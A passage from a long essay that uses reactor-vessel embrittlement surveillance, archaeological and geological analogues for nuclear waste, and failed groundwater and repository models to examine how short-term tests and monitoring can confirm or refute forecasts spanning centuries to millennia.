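The calculation assumes that the same mechanism controls the rate at both temperatures. Suppose that at 90 °C one reaction does 95% of the damage and has an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, while a second does 5% and has an activation energy of 30 kJ/mol. Cooling slows the first reaction far more than the second. At 25 °C the second reaction does two-thirds of the damage, and the total damage is 2.8 times the predicted amount. Every accelerated test, including attempts to train or prompt a weaker AI model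 to show later abilities early, depends on a similar assumption.

Researchers can check the condition by running the test at several temperatures and plotting the logarithm of the rate against 1/T. A single mechanism gives a straight line, and a bend suggests that another has taken over. But the reaction is slowest, and so hardest to measure, at the low temperatures that matter most.

### Steel that ages ahead of the vessel

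Nuclear power plants run a milder kind of accelerated test inside the reactor. The reactor pressure vessel is a thick steel tank that holds the fuel and the hot, pressurised water around it. Nobody has ever tried to replace one, according to *Addressing Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity for LTO* (Palm, 2025), a presentation from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI. The vessel's condition can therefore limit how long a plant runs.

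Neutrons leaking from the fuel gradually make the steel brittle. This steel tears slowly when warm and can snap when cold, and neutron damage raises the temperature at which it switches between the two. The vessel is still tough at its normal operating temperature of about 290 °C. The worst danger is an accident that cools the wall suddenly while the pressure is high, because an existing crack could then run through the wall.

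To follow the damage, operators place capsules of steel samples between the fuel and the vessel wall. The samples represent the plates and welds that the designers expected to suffer most. Because they sit closer to the fuel, they usually receive more neutrons than the wall does. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Direct Final Rule*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the lead factor as

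lead factor = neutron flux at the capsule ÷ highest neutron flux at the vessel's inner wall

where flux is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. With a lead factor of 3, steel that has spent 20 years in a capsule has received the dose that the wall will reach after 60. The NRC once required lead factors between one and three but dropped the fixed limits in 1979. In many boiling-water reactors the samples receive fewer neutrons than the wall, so they lag behind it.

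From time to time the operator removes a capsule, and technicians take out small notched bars called Charpy specimens. They break the bars with a heavy pendulum at a range of temperatures to find the temperature at which a bar absorbs 41 joules as it breaks. The embrittlement shift is the difference between this temperature and the one for fresh steel.

A lead factor of 3 is much smaller than an acceleration of 320, but the test is otherwise realistic, with nearly the same steel, temperature and radiation as at the wall. A capsule can also reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought of. If such a mechanism begins at the dose the wall will reach in year 60, it should appear in the capsule in year 20, as long as someone removes the capsule and tests it.

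### A trend curve that flattens too soon

Each reactor has only a few capsules, so operators also rely on a trend curve, a formula that predicts the shift from the dose and the composition of the steel. The main US curve dates from 1988. It multiplies a number for the steel's copper and nickel content by

f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

where f is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre, in units of 10¹⁹. Between f = 6 and f = 10 the dose rises by two-thirds, but the predicted shift rises by only 5%. Somewhat above f = 20 the curve peaks, and after that it predicts that more radiation will make the steel less brittle.

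In *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective*, Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022) explain that the curve's developers had 177 measurements, too few of them at high fluence to fit that part of the curve properly. The developers probably never expected anyone to use the curve at high fluence.

Rudland and colleagues, who work for the NRC, checked the curve against a newer set of 1,878 measurements from 13 countries. The curve begins to underpredict embrittlement in plates and forgings at a fluence of around 3 × 10¹⁹, and the error becomes statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹. There were too few high-fluence measurements of welds to tell whether the same happens in them. About 19% of all the measurements fell outside a band where only about 5% should have. Within 80 years of operation, 60% of US pressurised-water reactors will pass the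 lower of those fluences and 25% will pass the higher one.

### Precipitates that form late

The most likely cause is a kind of damage that starts slowly. Radiation helps copper atoms in the steel gather into clusters a few nanometres across. These clusters obstruct the tiny slips that let metal bend, so the steel becomes harder and more brittle. They form early and stop growing as the dissolved copper runs out.

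In the early 1990s the materials scientist Robert Odette and his colleagues calculated that manganese and nickel could form precipitates even in steel with little copper. They expected these to appear slowly and called them late blooming phases. Later work included silicon in the precipitates. According to *Thermodynamic and kinetic modeling of Mn-Ni-Si precipitates* (Ke, Wells and colleagues, 2017), researchers first reported such precipitates in a copper-free steel in 2004 and have since found them widely, including in capsules from working reactors. The precipitates need from 6 to more than 50 times the dose that copper clusters do.

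The delay follows from the energy of a small cluster. A cluster of n atoms with radius r changes the energy of the steel by

ΔG = n·Δg + 4πr²γ

Δg is the energy change per atom, which is negative if the precipitate is stable, and γ is the energy needed to create each unit of surface. In a very small cluster the surface energy dominates, so the cluster tends to dissolve. Only clusters above a critical size keep growing. Clusters can start at sites of radiation damage, but the energy released per atom is small, so they are slow to form.

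Once these precipitates are established, they have plenty of material to grow on, because the steel typically contains over ten times as much manganese, nickel and silicon as available copper. Hardening rises roughly with the square root of the amount of precipitate, so ten times as much precipitate would mean about three times the hardening, other things being equal.

A trend line through early data does little to show that precipitates will later grow rapidly, just as a plateau in glass dissolution does little to show that it will end. Odette's group used thermodynamics to warn of the precipitates about a decade before anyone saw them, but without a reliable date for their appearance. Ke and colleagues' model reproduces the slow start and rapid growth, but they had to fit four of its parameters to measured precipitates. The model also predicts that small differences in temperature can greatly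 change the outcome.

### A century and a half in fourteen months

Test reactors can deliver a lifetime's dose much faster than a capsule can. *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement* (Jacobs, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) lists an experiment that gave steel a fluence of 1.4 × 10²⁰ at a flux of 3.7 × 10¹², which takes about 14 months. At 3 × 10¹⁰, a typical flux for a vessel wall, the same fluence would take nearly 150 years.

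The same number of neutrons may do different damage at a high dose rate than at a low one. Atoms need time to move through the steel and form precipitates, so a fast dose could understate the embrittlement. A fast dose could also overstate it, because intense radiation pushes manganese, nickel and silicon towards damaged spots, and the resulting clusters might never appear at a low dose rate.

Much therefore depends on whether radiation creates these precipitates or only speeds up their formation. If they are stable without radiation, they should eventually form in a real vessel too. NSUF, a US programme that gives researchers access to test reactors, describes testing this by taking irradiated steel out of the reactor and keeping it at 425 °C. Precipitates that need radiation to remain stable should then dissolve. Ke and colleagues report that the precipitates survive long treatment at this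 temperature, which is 135 degrees hotter than a working vessel. Together with the capsules from real reactors, this is strong evidence that the mechanism operates in both accelerated tests and real reactors, but weaker evidence about how much precipitate a vessel will contain after 80 years.

Jacobs and colleagues trained neural networks on the test-reactor and surveillance results together, and predicted embrittlement better than the leading industry standard on every measure they tried. But their data include almost no steel that reached the fluence of an 80- or 100-year-old vessel at a low flux. Their predictions for such vessels therefore rely on a dose-rate effect inferred from steel that aged much faster.

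### The capsule that keeps being postponed

Real capsules could fill the gap, but operators have put off testing many of them. US rules date from a time when plants had 40-year licences, and they let operators delay testing the last capsule, or remove it and never test it. Rudland and colleagues found that some operators had counted the same last capsule as the evidence for 40 years of operation, then for 60, then for 80. One plant already has approval to run for 80 years, while its most heavily irradiated samples represent about 25 years.

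At such a plant the early results may agree well with the trend curve. The NRC staff warn that if the operator keeps relying on them, it could underestimate the shift by up to 100 °C. The operator would be extrapolating by a factor of about three, in a material that researchers have studied for more than 50 years. For the copper from Äspö, the factor is 5,000.

None of this means that the vessels are unsafe today. For a sample of 21 reactors chosen mainly for their high doses, NRC staff estimated that the chance of a sudden cooling accident driving a crack through the vessel wall would stay below one in a million each year for 80 years of operation. The staff have high confidence in the plants now running, but they said in a presentation that they expect sparse monitoring and the faulty curve to affect that confidence after about ten years.

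Industry is now trying to produce the missing data. According to Palm, US operators have tested 48 capsules at fluences above 3 × 10¹⁹ but only four above 8 × 10¹⁹. EPRI returned steel that had already spent years in reactors to reactors in two new capsules, one in 2016 and one in 2018. Ten years in these capsules add about as much fluence as 37 years at a typical vessel wall. The first capsule should come out in 2027 and the second around 2035. For boiling-water reactors, engineers attached a capsule to the steel shroud around the core in 2023 to expose it to a higher flux.

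The rules are changing more slowly. The NRC's commissioners approved work on new surveillance requirements in July 2025, but the work still had no schedule in June 2026 (Poehler, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*, 2026). The commissioners also told staff to explore using AI to analyse existing embrittlement data, as a supplement to testing more samples. AI analysis couldn't replace the samples, because existing data are scarcest for old vessels. The NRC scheduled a meeting for 17 November 2026 on topics including updated trend curves and more flexible surveillance (NRC, *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation*, 2026).

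### Roman glass on the seabed

A capsule can run decades ahead of its vessel, but a repository needs evidence about millennia. Archaeologists and geologists can supply materials that old, which waste researchers call archaeological or natural analogues, but rarely the right ones. Thorpe and Corkhill (2021) point out in *What can shipwreck glasses reveal about the durability of vitrified nuclear waste?* that the borosilicate glass most countries use for nuclear waste has existed for little over a century.

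One of the best substitutes comes from a Roman ship that sank near the French island of Embiez about 1,800 years ago. It carried eighteen tonnes of raw glass in blocks of up to 25 kilograms, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Ouest Embiez 1 (Var)*. The blocks lay 56 metres down in seawater at a steady 15 °C. Like waste glass, they had cracked as they cooled after manufacture, and the cracks gave water more surface to attack.

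*The use of natural and archeological analogues for understanding the long-term behavior* (Libourel, Verney-Carron and colleagues, 2011) reports how deeply the water had altered the glass on either side of the cracks. The last two columns below are averages and simple extrapolations from those measurements.

| Position | Altered depth in 1,800 years | Average per year | Depth after 100,000 years at that rate |
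|---|---|---|---|
| Outer cracks | 400–500 micrometres | 220–280 nm | 22–28 mm |
| Inner cracks | 5–30 micrometres | 3–17 nm | 0.3–1.7 mm |

Fresh seawater kept reaching the outer cracks and carrying away dissolved glass, so the glass there dissolved at its fast initial rate for all 1,800 years. The water inside the block hardly moved. It became saturated with dissolved glass, and the products of the reaction gradually sealed the cracks.

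A model that combined these two effects, using reaction rates from laboratory experiments, reproduced the pattern. This is a demanding test because no single average rate could have fitted both the outside and the inside of the same block. However, *Study of archaeological analogs for the validation of nuclear glass long-term behavior* describes how one project both developed the model and validated it on this glass. The modellers could therefore have known the pattern while they worked, so their result was not a forecast.

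The agreement supports the general method of building a long prediction from short experiments. It is much weaker evidence about the durability of waste glass, because durability depends so much on composition. Libourel and colleagues compared pieces of ninth-century stained glass buried at Rouen. Water had altered the soda-rich glass to a depth of about 30 micrometres and some potash-rich glass to more than 1,000. Across their medieval samples, composition changed the corrosion rate almost a hundredfold, whereas burying a glass instead of leaving it in a window changed the rate only six- or sevenfold.

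The Embiez glass is about 70% silica and 20% soda and is not a borosilicate. It also had no steel container around it, and laboratory experiments suggest that corroding iron keeps glass dissolving faster than it would in water alone.

Volcanic glass offers a much longer record, and its silica content is close to that of waste glass. But scientists know far less about the water and temperatures it has been exposed to. Researchers often have to choose between an older analogue and one with a known history, and the wreck is valuable because its surroundings were so stable.

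### A cannon and two uranium deposits

Swedish researchers used a gun from the warship Kronan, which sank in the Baltic in 1676, as an analogue for the copper canister. *A 17th Century Bronze Cannon as Analogue for Radioactive Waste Disposal* (Hallberg, Östlund and Wadsten, 1987) reports their study of the gun, which had stood muzzle down in clay on the seabed for about three centuries.

Bronze is mostly copper, and the clay makes the gun a closer comparison than a church bell or a roof. But the gun also contains tin, and seabed clay is much looser than compacted bentonite. As with the copper from Äspö, the total loss alone doesn't show how much came from fast early corrosion by oxygen and how much from the slower corrosion that followed.

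Uranium ore provides a much longer record. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich deposit of uranium oxide, chemically similar to reactor fuel, has lain more than 400 metres underground for about 1.3 billion years. A layer of clay surrounds it, and radioactivity at the surface shows no sign of the ore. The deposit has been through repeated ice ages, so it is relevant to the erosion of clay by meltwater. The clay is an imperfect comparison for the 35-centimetre bentonite layer because it is metres thick and mainly illite, which does not swell as bentonite does.

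Unlike ordinary ore, parts of the uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon once acted as natural nuclear reactors. About two billion years ago, fissile uranium-235 made up 3.7% of natural uranium, compared with 0.7% today, and water in the ore slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. The reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced plutonium and many of the same fission products as a nuclear power station.

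Much of the plutonium at Oklo stayed in the ore until it decayed, while most of the caesium and the gases xenon and krypton escaped. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so almost all of it had decayed within 250,000 years. Oklo is therefore evidence about plutonium over a few hundred thousand years, the period a repository has to cover, rather than over two billion.

The ore in both deposits formed in place, under chemical conditions that favoured it. Spent fuel, by contrast, arrives hot and intensely radioactive, through tunnels that have let in air. The deposits contain no copper canisters, so they are evidence about how the fuel and the rock behave after a canister has failed.

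### What corroded away is not in museums

Ancient objects can be studied only if they survived, which biases the record more for some objects than for others. A bronze coin one millimetre thick, corroding from both sides, disappears within 2,000 years if each side loses more than 0.25 micrometres a year. A museum could hold ten thousand Roman coins that all corroded more slowly than that on average, no matter how common faster corrosion was. A gun barrel several centimetres thick would survive three centuries at a hundred times that rate.

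The highest corrosion rate an object can show is roughly the thickness it had to lose divided by its age. Thick, fairly young objects are therefore the most trustworthy, and on this count the cannon is better evidence than the coins. The Embiez blocks are also good evidence, since even the fastest alteration went only half a millimetre deep. Archaeologists found them as a cargo, so nobody had picked out the best-preserved pieces beforehand. But people still had to find the wreck and the cannon, and sites that preserve things badly leave less to find.

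The bias is severe for uranium deposits. Suppose 1,000 deposits like Cigar Lake once existed. If 90% lasted, geologists would have 900 to find, and if only 1% lasted, they would have about ten. The chance that at least one survives is almost exactly 1 in both cases, so Cigar Lake's existence barely helps distinguish them. Better evidence would need a count of the deposits that dissolved, but those may have left little trace.

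A single surviving example can still refute a universal claim. The uranium ore at Cigar Lake would disprove a claim that groundwater always dissolves uranium oxide within a million years. We can't calculate a dissolution rate from the ore because we don't know its history, but its survival is enough to refute the claim.

An analogue can also show that a mechanism persists, as the sealing of the inner cracks did for 1,800 years at Embiez. It can also give the order of magnitude of a rate for a similar material in similar conditions. It cannot give the probability that a canister will fail, because that requires knowing how many comparable objects failed. An SKB report on long-buried metals describes the aim of such studies as supporting evidence.

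Old materials may be most useful for checking accelerated tests. A sixteenth-century ironworks at Glinet in France left slag containing glass and metal, which has lain in oxygen-free groundwater ever since. Researchers made fresh glass of the same composition and kept it for 120 days at 50 °C in a simulated crack. Libourel and colleagues report that the chemical layers on the new glass closely resembled those on the old. This suggests that the quick, warm test reproduced the slow reaction, although similar layers do not prove that the rates scale as the Arrhenius equation predicts. Corrosion researchers could try the same with the Kronan cannon by heating new bronze of the same composition in Baltic clay and comparing the corrosion products.

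## When observations overturn the model

A safety case uses failure-free years, early readings, corrosion rates and Roman glass as inputs to a model or as checks on its results. The model then produces the figures for year 100,000. SKB's estimate that pierced canisters would release nothing for about 1,000 years is one such model result. Nobody can compare it with a measurement, but other results from the same models can be compared with decades of data. How much confidence should people gain when those results match the data?

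### Two aquifers with one water table

Hydrologists have argued about this for decades, and a simple case shows why. Two parallel streams lie a distance L apart, and rain soaks into the ground between them. The water table forms a low mound, whose height at a distance x from one stream is approximately

h(x) = h₀ + (w/2T)·x(L − x)

Here h₀ is the water level in the streams, w is the rate at which rain reaches the water table, and T is the transmissivity, a measure of how easily the ground lets water through. Only the ratio w/T affects the shape of the mound, so doubling both values leaves the water table unchanged. Water-level measurements therefore can't distinguish the doubled values from the original ones, however many wells are used. But with the doubled values, twice as much water moves through the same pores, so a dissolved contaminant reaches the stream in half the time.

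Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, call this non-uniqueness and argue more generally that models of natural systems cannot be verified. Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. A model of a rock formation is always open, because its inputs are incomplete and geologists usually measure them on a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model. Two wrong assumptions can also cancel each other out, so a faulty model can fit the data.

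A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is true. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with data can partly confirm a model, and that more numerous and varied observations make the model more probable, but they deny that any amount of agreement can prove it true.

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) concluded in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that scientists can test and invalidate groundwater models but never validate them. They used case histories from South Dakota, New Mexico and California to show that calibration, the adjustment of a model's inputs until its results match the measurements, does not lead to a unique answer. A year later, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) added in *Ground-water models* that the public takes "validated" to mean correct, which few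 modellers would claim their models are.

The logical part of this argument applies to every empirical claim, including those behind bridges and vaccines, so a regulator can't use it to decide which models to distrust. Non-uniqueness is more useful because it is specific. In the case of the two streams, it shows what the water levels can't determine, and that measuring either the flow into the streams or the age of the water would settle it.

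### Enough confidence for a decision

The French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews the exchange. De Marsily's group wanted enough confidence for engineering rather than certainty. They pointed out that groundwater models rest on conservation of mass and on Darcy's law, which makes flow proportional to the pressure gradient. Nobody seriously expects either to fail in ordinary conditions. The uncertain parts are the rock's properties and layout, which modellers can test against data they did not use for calibration.

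Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, who planned model tests for the proposed US repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, took a similar view. They conceded that no one can validate a model, then redefined validation as "a process of building confidence". Oreskes and colleagues found this almost incomprehensible. They were right to object to the word "validation", but the practice is defensible. A regulator has to make a decision, and leaving the waste in surface stores also relies on a forecast that institutions will look after it.

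A safety case doesn't require knowing which model is correct if every plausible model gives an acceptable result. In the example of the two streams, an analyst could assume the highest rainfall and transmissivity that anyone can defend. If the contaminant still took 50,000 years to arrive, it wouldn't matter which version was right. Such a calculation is called a bounding case, and SKB's calculation with 6,000 pierced canisters is an example.

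Bounding also has limits, because a bounding case covers only the processes that somebody has thought of. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, warn that whether an assumption is cautious depends on the impact in question, and that several cautious assumptions may contradict each other. For example, assuming that clay wets quickly is pessimistic about how soon a copper canister comes under load, but optimistic about how long sulphide gas can reach it.

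For this reason, some hydrologists develop several conceptual models side by side. A conceptual model describes the rock layers, where water enters and leaves, and which processes matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities* (2003) gives the agency's licensing staff a procedure for formulating rival models, ranking them and combining their predictions. Ideally the set would include every plausible model, but Enemark and colleagues note that this is impossible in practice. They reviewed 59 studies that used alternative models and found that few followed the existing advice on constructing them.

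### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A model with enough adjustable inputs can match almost any record. It is almost certain to fit whether or not its underlying concept is right, so the fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Bredehoeft (2003) likewise notes in *From Models to Performance Assessment* that modellers can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model well.

In an exercise published in 1988, graduate students calibrated models of an aquifer whose properties their teachers largely knew, then forecast the water levels in pumping wells after changes to a river. According to *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019), how well a model was calibrated was unrelated to how well it forecast the levels.

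A prediction made in advance is a better test because it can fail. Suppose a model predicts that a sensor will read between 57 and 63 °C in five years. If the model is right, the reading has a 95% chance of falling in that range. If it is wrong, the reading might fall anywhere between 40 and 100 °C with equal probability, so it has a 10% chance of falling in the predicted range. A reading in that range then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in the model's favor. The ratio drops to 1 if all the serious rival models predict the same temperature.

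Modellers often imitate prediction by calibrating a model on the first part of the data and comparing its results with the held-back second part. Oreskes and colleagues object that the comparison is usually unfavourable and that modellers then adjust the inputs again, which turns the comparison into more calibration. The held-back data count as a test only if modellers keep bad results on record.

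Even a clean test of this kind may be too easy, because the second half of a record usually resembles the first. In 1986 the hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed four tests of increasing difficulty, which Andréassian describes. In the simplest, the modeller calibrates on one period and predicts another. A harder version uses contrasting periods, such as one wet and one dry. The other two tests move the model to a neighbouring river basin, first under similar conditions and then under contrasting ones. Developers who check forecasts of an AI model's behaviour after release also choose between easy and hard tests. For a repository, the hardest relevant test would be to calibrate on today's groundwater and predict the groundwater under a melting ice sheet. No site can provide that test within a monitoring window, although rock near present-day glaciers gives some idea of those conditions.

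### FEBEX and its copy in Madrid

Underground laboratories let researchers compare advance predictions with years of measurements under fairly realistic conditions. In 1997 researchers at Grimsel in the Swiss Alps switched on two heaters in a tunnel packed with blocks of compacted bentonite clay. This was FEBEX, the experiment that later yielded the copper coupon with the deep pit. According to Birkholzer, Houseworth and Tsang in *Geologic Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste*, the heaters stood in for waste canisters and kept the clay's surface at 100 °C, while hundreds of sensors recorded what happened in the clay and the rock. The researchers removed one heater in 2002 and left the other running until 2015.

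Ten modelling groups from Europe, North America and Asia received data on the site and materials and predicted the results. Their accuracy depended on which quantity they were predicting.

| Quantity | How the predictions compared with measurements | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in the clay | Generally close | Heat conduction is well understood, and the heater temperature was fixed |
| Moisture in the clay | Right pattern in the first years | Depends on how clay conducts water as it swells |
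| Stress in the clay | Wide spread | Depends on swelling and on small gaps, and is hard to measure |
| Water pressure in the rock during tunnelling | Several groups missed a rise | Depends on how stress in the rock squeezes its water |

The good temperature result gives only limited support to the thermal model. The heaters were held at 100 °C and the granite at the other end was cool, so any sensible model would have predicted reasonable temperatures in between. The electrical power needed to hold the heaters at 100 °C was a better test, because nobody had fixed it in advance.

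A second version of the experiment made the moisture results the most instructive. Engineers at a laboratory in Madrid packed the same clay around two heaters in a steel cylinder and supplied the water themselves, so that irregular rock could not affect the results. For about three years the clay took up water much as the standard model had predicted. Then the wetting near the heaters slowed, while in the model the clay continued towards saturation.

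Modellers found at least three possible explanations. Water in very dense clay might not move until the pressure gradient passes a threshold. The temperature difference might drive water away from the heater. Or the clay might swell into its own larger pores and narrow them. Adding any of these to the model brought it closer to the measurements, but the long-term outcomes may differ. A threshold could leave the innermost clay permanently short of saturation, whereas narrower pores might only delay saturation.

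If the Madrid experiment had ended after three years, it would have counted as a success for the standard model. The slower wetting isn't necessarily dangerous, but it could expose the copper to sulphide gas for longer.

### Models that learn from the sensors

The European project MODATS ran from 2021 to 2024 and used data from five long-running experiments to improve how repository operators handle monitoring data. *Management of the monitoring data acquisition uncertainties within deep geological repositories* (Laikari and Hellä, 2025) lists the experiments: the Full-Scale Emplacement test at Mont Terri in Switzerland, the Prototype Repository at Äspö in Sweden, PRACLAY in the Belgian clay laboratory HADES, the POPLU tunnel plug at Onkalo, and the ALC1605 experiment at Bure in France.

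Much of the project dealt with checking measurements, because no one can say that a model is wrong without knowing that the data are reliable. Over decades, sensors drift, data go missing, and people lose the notes that would explain a sudden jump. Laikari and Hellä recommend analysing many sensors together and checking them against a log of known events. They also advise operators to keep as much raw data as possible. This is important for testing models because software that removes anomalies might also remove the first sign that a model has failed.

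The MODATS partners also built early versions of digital twins, which are computer models of a repository that continuously take in new measurements. A digital twin could help an operator notice a strange reading quickly, but it is weak evidence for a long-horizon claim because a model that adjusts itself to each new measurement will tend to agree with the data even if its underlying concept is wrong. Operators could avoid this problem with little effort by storing a frozen copy of the model every few years and comparing each copy's predictions with later measurements.

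### Plutonium outside the trenches

A short monitoring record can overturn a forecast that covers thousands of years. In 1963 Kentucky licensed a company to bury low-level radioactive waste in trenches at Maxey Flats. The shale at the site lets very little water through, and plutonium normally clings to clay minerals. One widely quoted early forecast was that plutonium would move half an inch in 24,000 years. By the mid-1970s, state and federal investigators had found small amounts of it hundreds of metres from the trenches. Even 100 metres in ten years is about 19 million times the forecast speed.

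The usual model compares the speed of a contaminant with that of the water:

speed of contaminant = speed of water ÷ (1 + ρK/n)

where ρ is the density of the ground, n is its porosity, and K expresses how strongly the contaminant sticks to it. With a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre, a porosity of 0.2 and a K of 1,000 millilitres per gram, the contaminant moves 10,000 times slower than the water. But some of the waste contained EDTA, a cleaning chemical that binds to plutonium and keeps it dissolved. If that reduced K to 10, the plutonium would move about 100 times faster than expected.

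Water also reached the waste more easily than planned. Rain soaked through the trench covers and collected above the shale, which let little water through. In 1977 workers found contaminated water seeping into a new trench through a thin, fractured layer of sandstone, and the site closed that year.

The plutonium itself is harder to interpret, because some of it probably travelled over the surface, through spills, runoff and the evaporator the operator used to dispose of trench water. Such plutonium refutes the claim that the site would contain its waste, but not the calculation of how plutonium moves through shale. The seepage through the sandstone was more relevant to the later failure, because it revealed a path that the original concept had left out.

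### Brine in a dry mine

Between 1967 and 1978 West Germany put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony. Salt was attractive because it had stayed dry for many millions of years, and the mine's defenders regarded flooding as practically impossible. Brine has flowed in from the surrounding rock since 1988, in recent decades at about 12 cubic metres a day.

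The inflow could lead directly to failure, because water can dissolve more salt, weaken the mine, corrode the drums and eventually carry radioactive material out. It became visible as soon as ten years after the last drum went in because its cause was already active. Decades of mining had left large chambers close to the edge of the salt, and as they deformed, the rock beside them cracked.

Two neighbouring shafts, Asse I and Asse III, had flooded early in the twentieth century, so people could have suspected that Asse II might flood before the first drum arrived. In 1979 a local engineer, Hans-Helge Jürgens, warned that it could flood too. The age of the salt was good evidence about how undisturbed salt behaves, but the waste was put in salt that had already been mined. Asse is therefore weak evidence against a purpose-built repository in untouched salt.

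### Young water at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain was to hold nuclear waste in dry volcanic rock well above the water table. Planners assumed that the little rain that soaked in would move down very slowly. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s made it possible to check this, because they released large amounts of chlorine-36, a rare radioactive form of chlorine, into the atmosphere, and rain carried it into the soil. Rock with chlorine-36 levels far above natural background must have been in contact with water that fell within the past half-century.

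In the 1990s, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory found such a signal at several places in an exploratory tunnel, mostly near faults. According to the Reynolds School of Journalism at the University of Nevada, Reno, water seemed to have passed through more than 1,300 feet of rock in under 50 years, rather than the thousands of years estimated earlier.

This is the measurement of water age that was missing from the example of the two streams. It was also relevant to a real failure mode, since water can corrode waste packages and carry radioactive material away. However, it showed only that some water had travelled quickly, not how much. The signal could look much the same whether 1% or 10% of the water ran down fractures while the rest moved slowly through the pores, but the consequences for the waste would be quite different.

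Then other laboratories failed to reproduce the result. The US Geological Survey and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed new samples from the tunnel, including some from one of the faults where Los Alamos had found the strongest signal, and found no clear trace of bomb-test chlorine. The laboratories had prepared their samples differently. Rough crushing or long soaking can release old chloride from inside the rock and dilute a real signal, but contamination could equally have produced a false one. Researchers were still trying to resolve the disagreement in 2006. *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* lists a report for the Department of Energy from that year with "previously conflicting results" in its title.

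The dispute was never fully resolved, so chlorine-36 is weaker evidence against slow flow than people often suppose. The evidence still led the department to allow for fast flow along fractures in its later calculations, which is sensible if nobody can rule it out.

In 1989 Jerry Szymanski, a geologist at the department, made a more radical but less successful challenge to the model. He proposed that movements along faults had repeatedly driven hot water up from below. Harper (2022) defends the idea in *Questioning the conceptual model* and points to minerals that had formed at 70 to 90 °C within 50 metres of the surface. At first, the minerals were consistent with water flowing either up or down. But a panel of the US National Research Council rejected Szymanski's account in 1992, and other researchers later dated the warm-water minerals to millions of years ago. A rival model deserves a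 test, but fitting one set of observations doesn't make it as likely as the established model.

### Two centimetres of uplift in Algeria

At In Salah, companies separated carbon dioxide from natural gas and, from 2004, injected it into a layer of sandstone about 1.9 kilometres under the Sahara. They planned to store roughly 17 million tonnes. About 900 metres of mudstone and other rock above the sandstone were supposed to keep the carbon dioxide in place for thousands of years.

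Satellite radar soon showed the ground above the injection wells rising by about 5 millimetres a year, and the uplift eventually reached around 2 centimetres. This was compatible with a sound store, since gas under pressure makes the sandstone swell. But above one well the uplift had two parallel ridges with a dip between them. A swelling horizontal layer should produce a single dome, while a steep crack pushes up the ground on either side as it opens. The shape of the uplift was therefore a good indicator of a damaged seal, unlike the amount.

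Models of the uplift suggested that the crack had reached the lower part of the caprock, and a seismic survey in 2009 found a matching feature. The operators reduced the injection pressure and stopped injecting in 2011, after storing about 3.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nobody has reported carbon dioxide leaking through the caprock. The observations refuted the assumption that injection at that pressure would leave the caprock undamaged, but not the much broader claim that the gas will stay underground.

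### How often the concept changes

Maxey Flats, Asse, Yucca Mountain and In Salah are well known because something unexpected happened there, so we can't use them to estimate how often surprises occur. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, tried to estimate the rate for groundwater models. He defined a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and concluded from a limited collection of case histories that surprises occur in 20 to 30% of model analyses.

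The sample was neither large nor random. If five of twenty models had surprises, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49%. Hydrologists may also be more likely to write about a model that failed, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimate could also be too low, because each case history ends at some point, and a model that held up for fifteen years may still be overturned in the sixteenth. The count also depends on someone's judgment of whether new data overturned a concept or only corrected it.

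Models do worse when judged by the stricter standard of forecast accuracy. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, which are studies that compare an old forecast with what happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, in some cases because the concept was wrong and in others because conditions had changed. This doesn't contradict Bredehoeft, because a forecast can be inaccurate even when its concept is valid.

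Bredehoeft's figure of 25% counts surprises per analysis, not per century, so it can't serve as the probability that a repository will fail. Many surprises also have no effect on safety or even improve it, and developers study a repository site far longer than modellers study a typical aquifer, which gives them more time to find mistakes before they apply for a licence. But 25% is still a useful starting estimate of the chance that a conceptual model is wrong. An expert who puts that chance at 1% is claiming to do 25 times better than the modellers in Bredehoeft's collection, and should be able to explain why. Such an explanation may well exist for heat flow around a canister, where the physics is simple, but it is harder to find for water in fractured rock.

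The risk also grows with the number of models a safety case relies on. If it relied on five independent conceptual models, each with a 25% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would be 76%. A good safety case can therefore withstand a surprise in any single model.

### Why refuting is easier

A short monitoring record can be strong evidence against a long-horizon claim even when it could never have been strong evidence for it. Suppose a claim implies that no young water will appear in a tunnel. A survey has a 1% chance of reporting young water by mistake if the claim is true, and a 50% chance of finding some if it is false.

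| Result of the survey | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Young water | 50 to 1 against | 15% |
| No young water | about 2 to 1 in favour | 95% |

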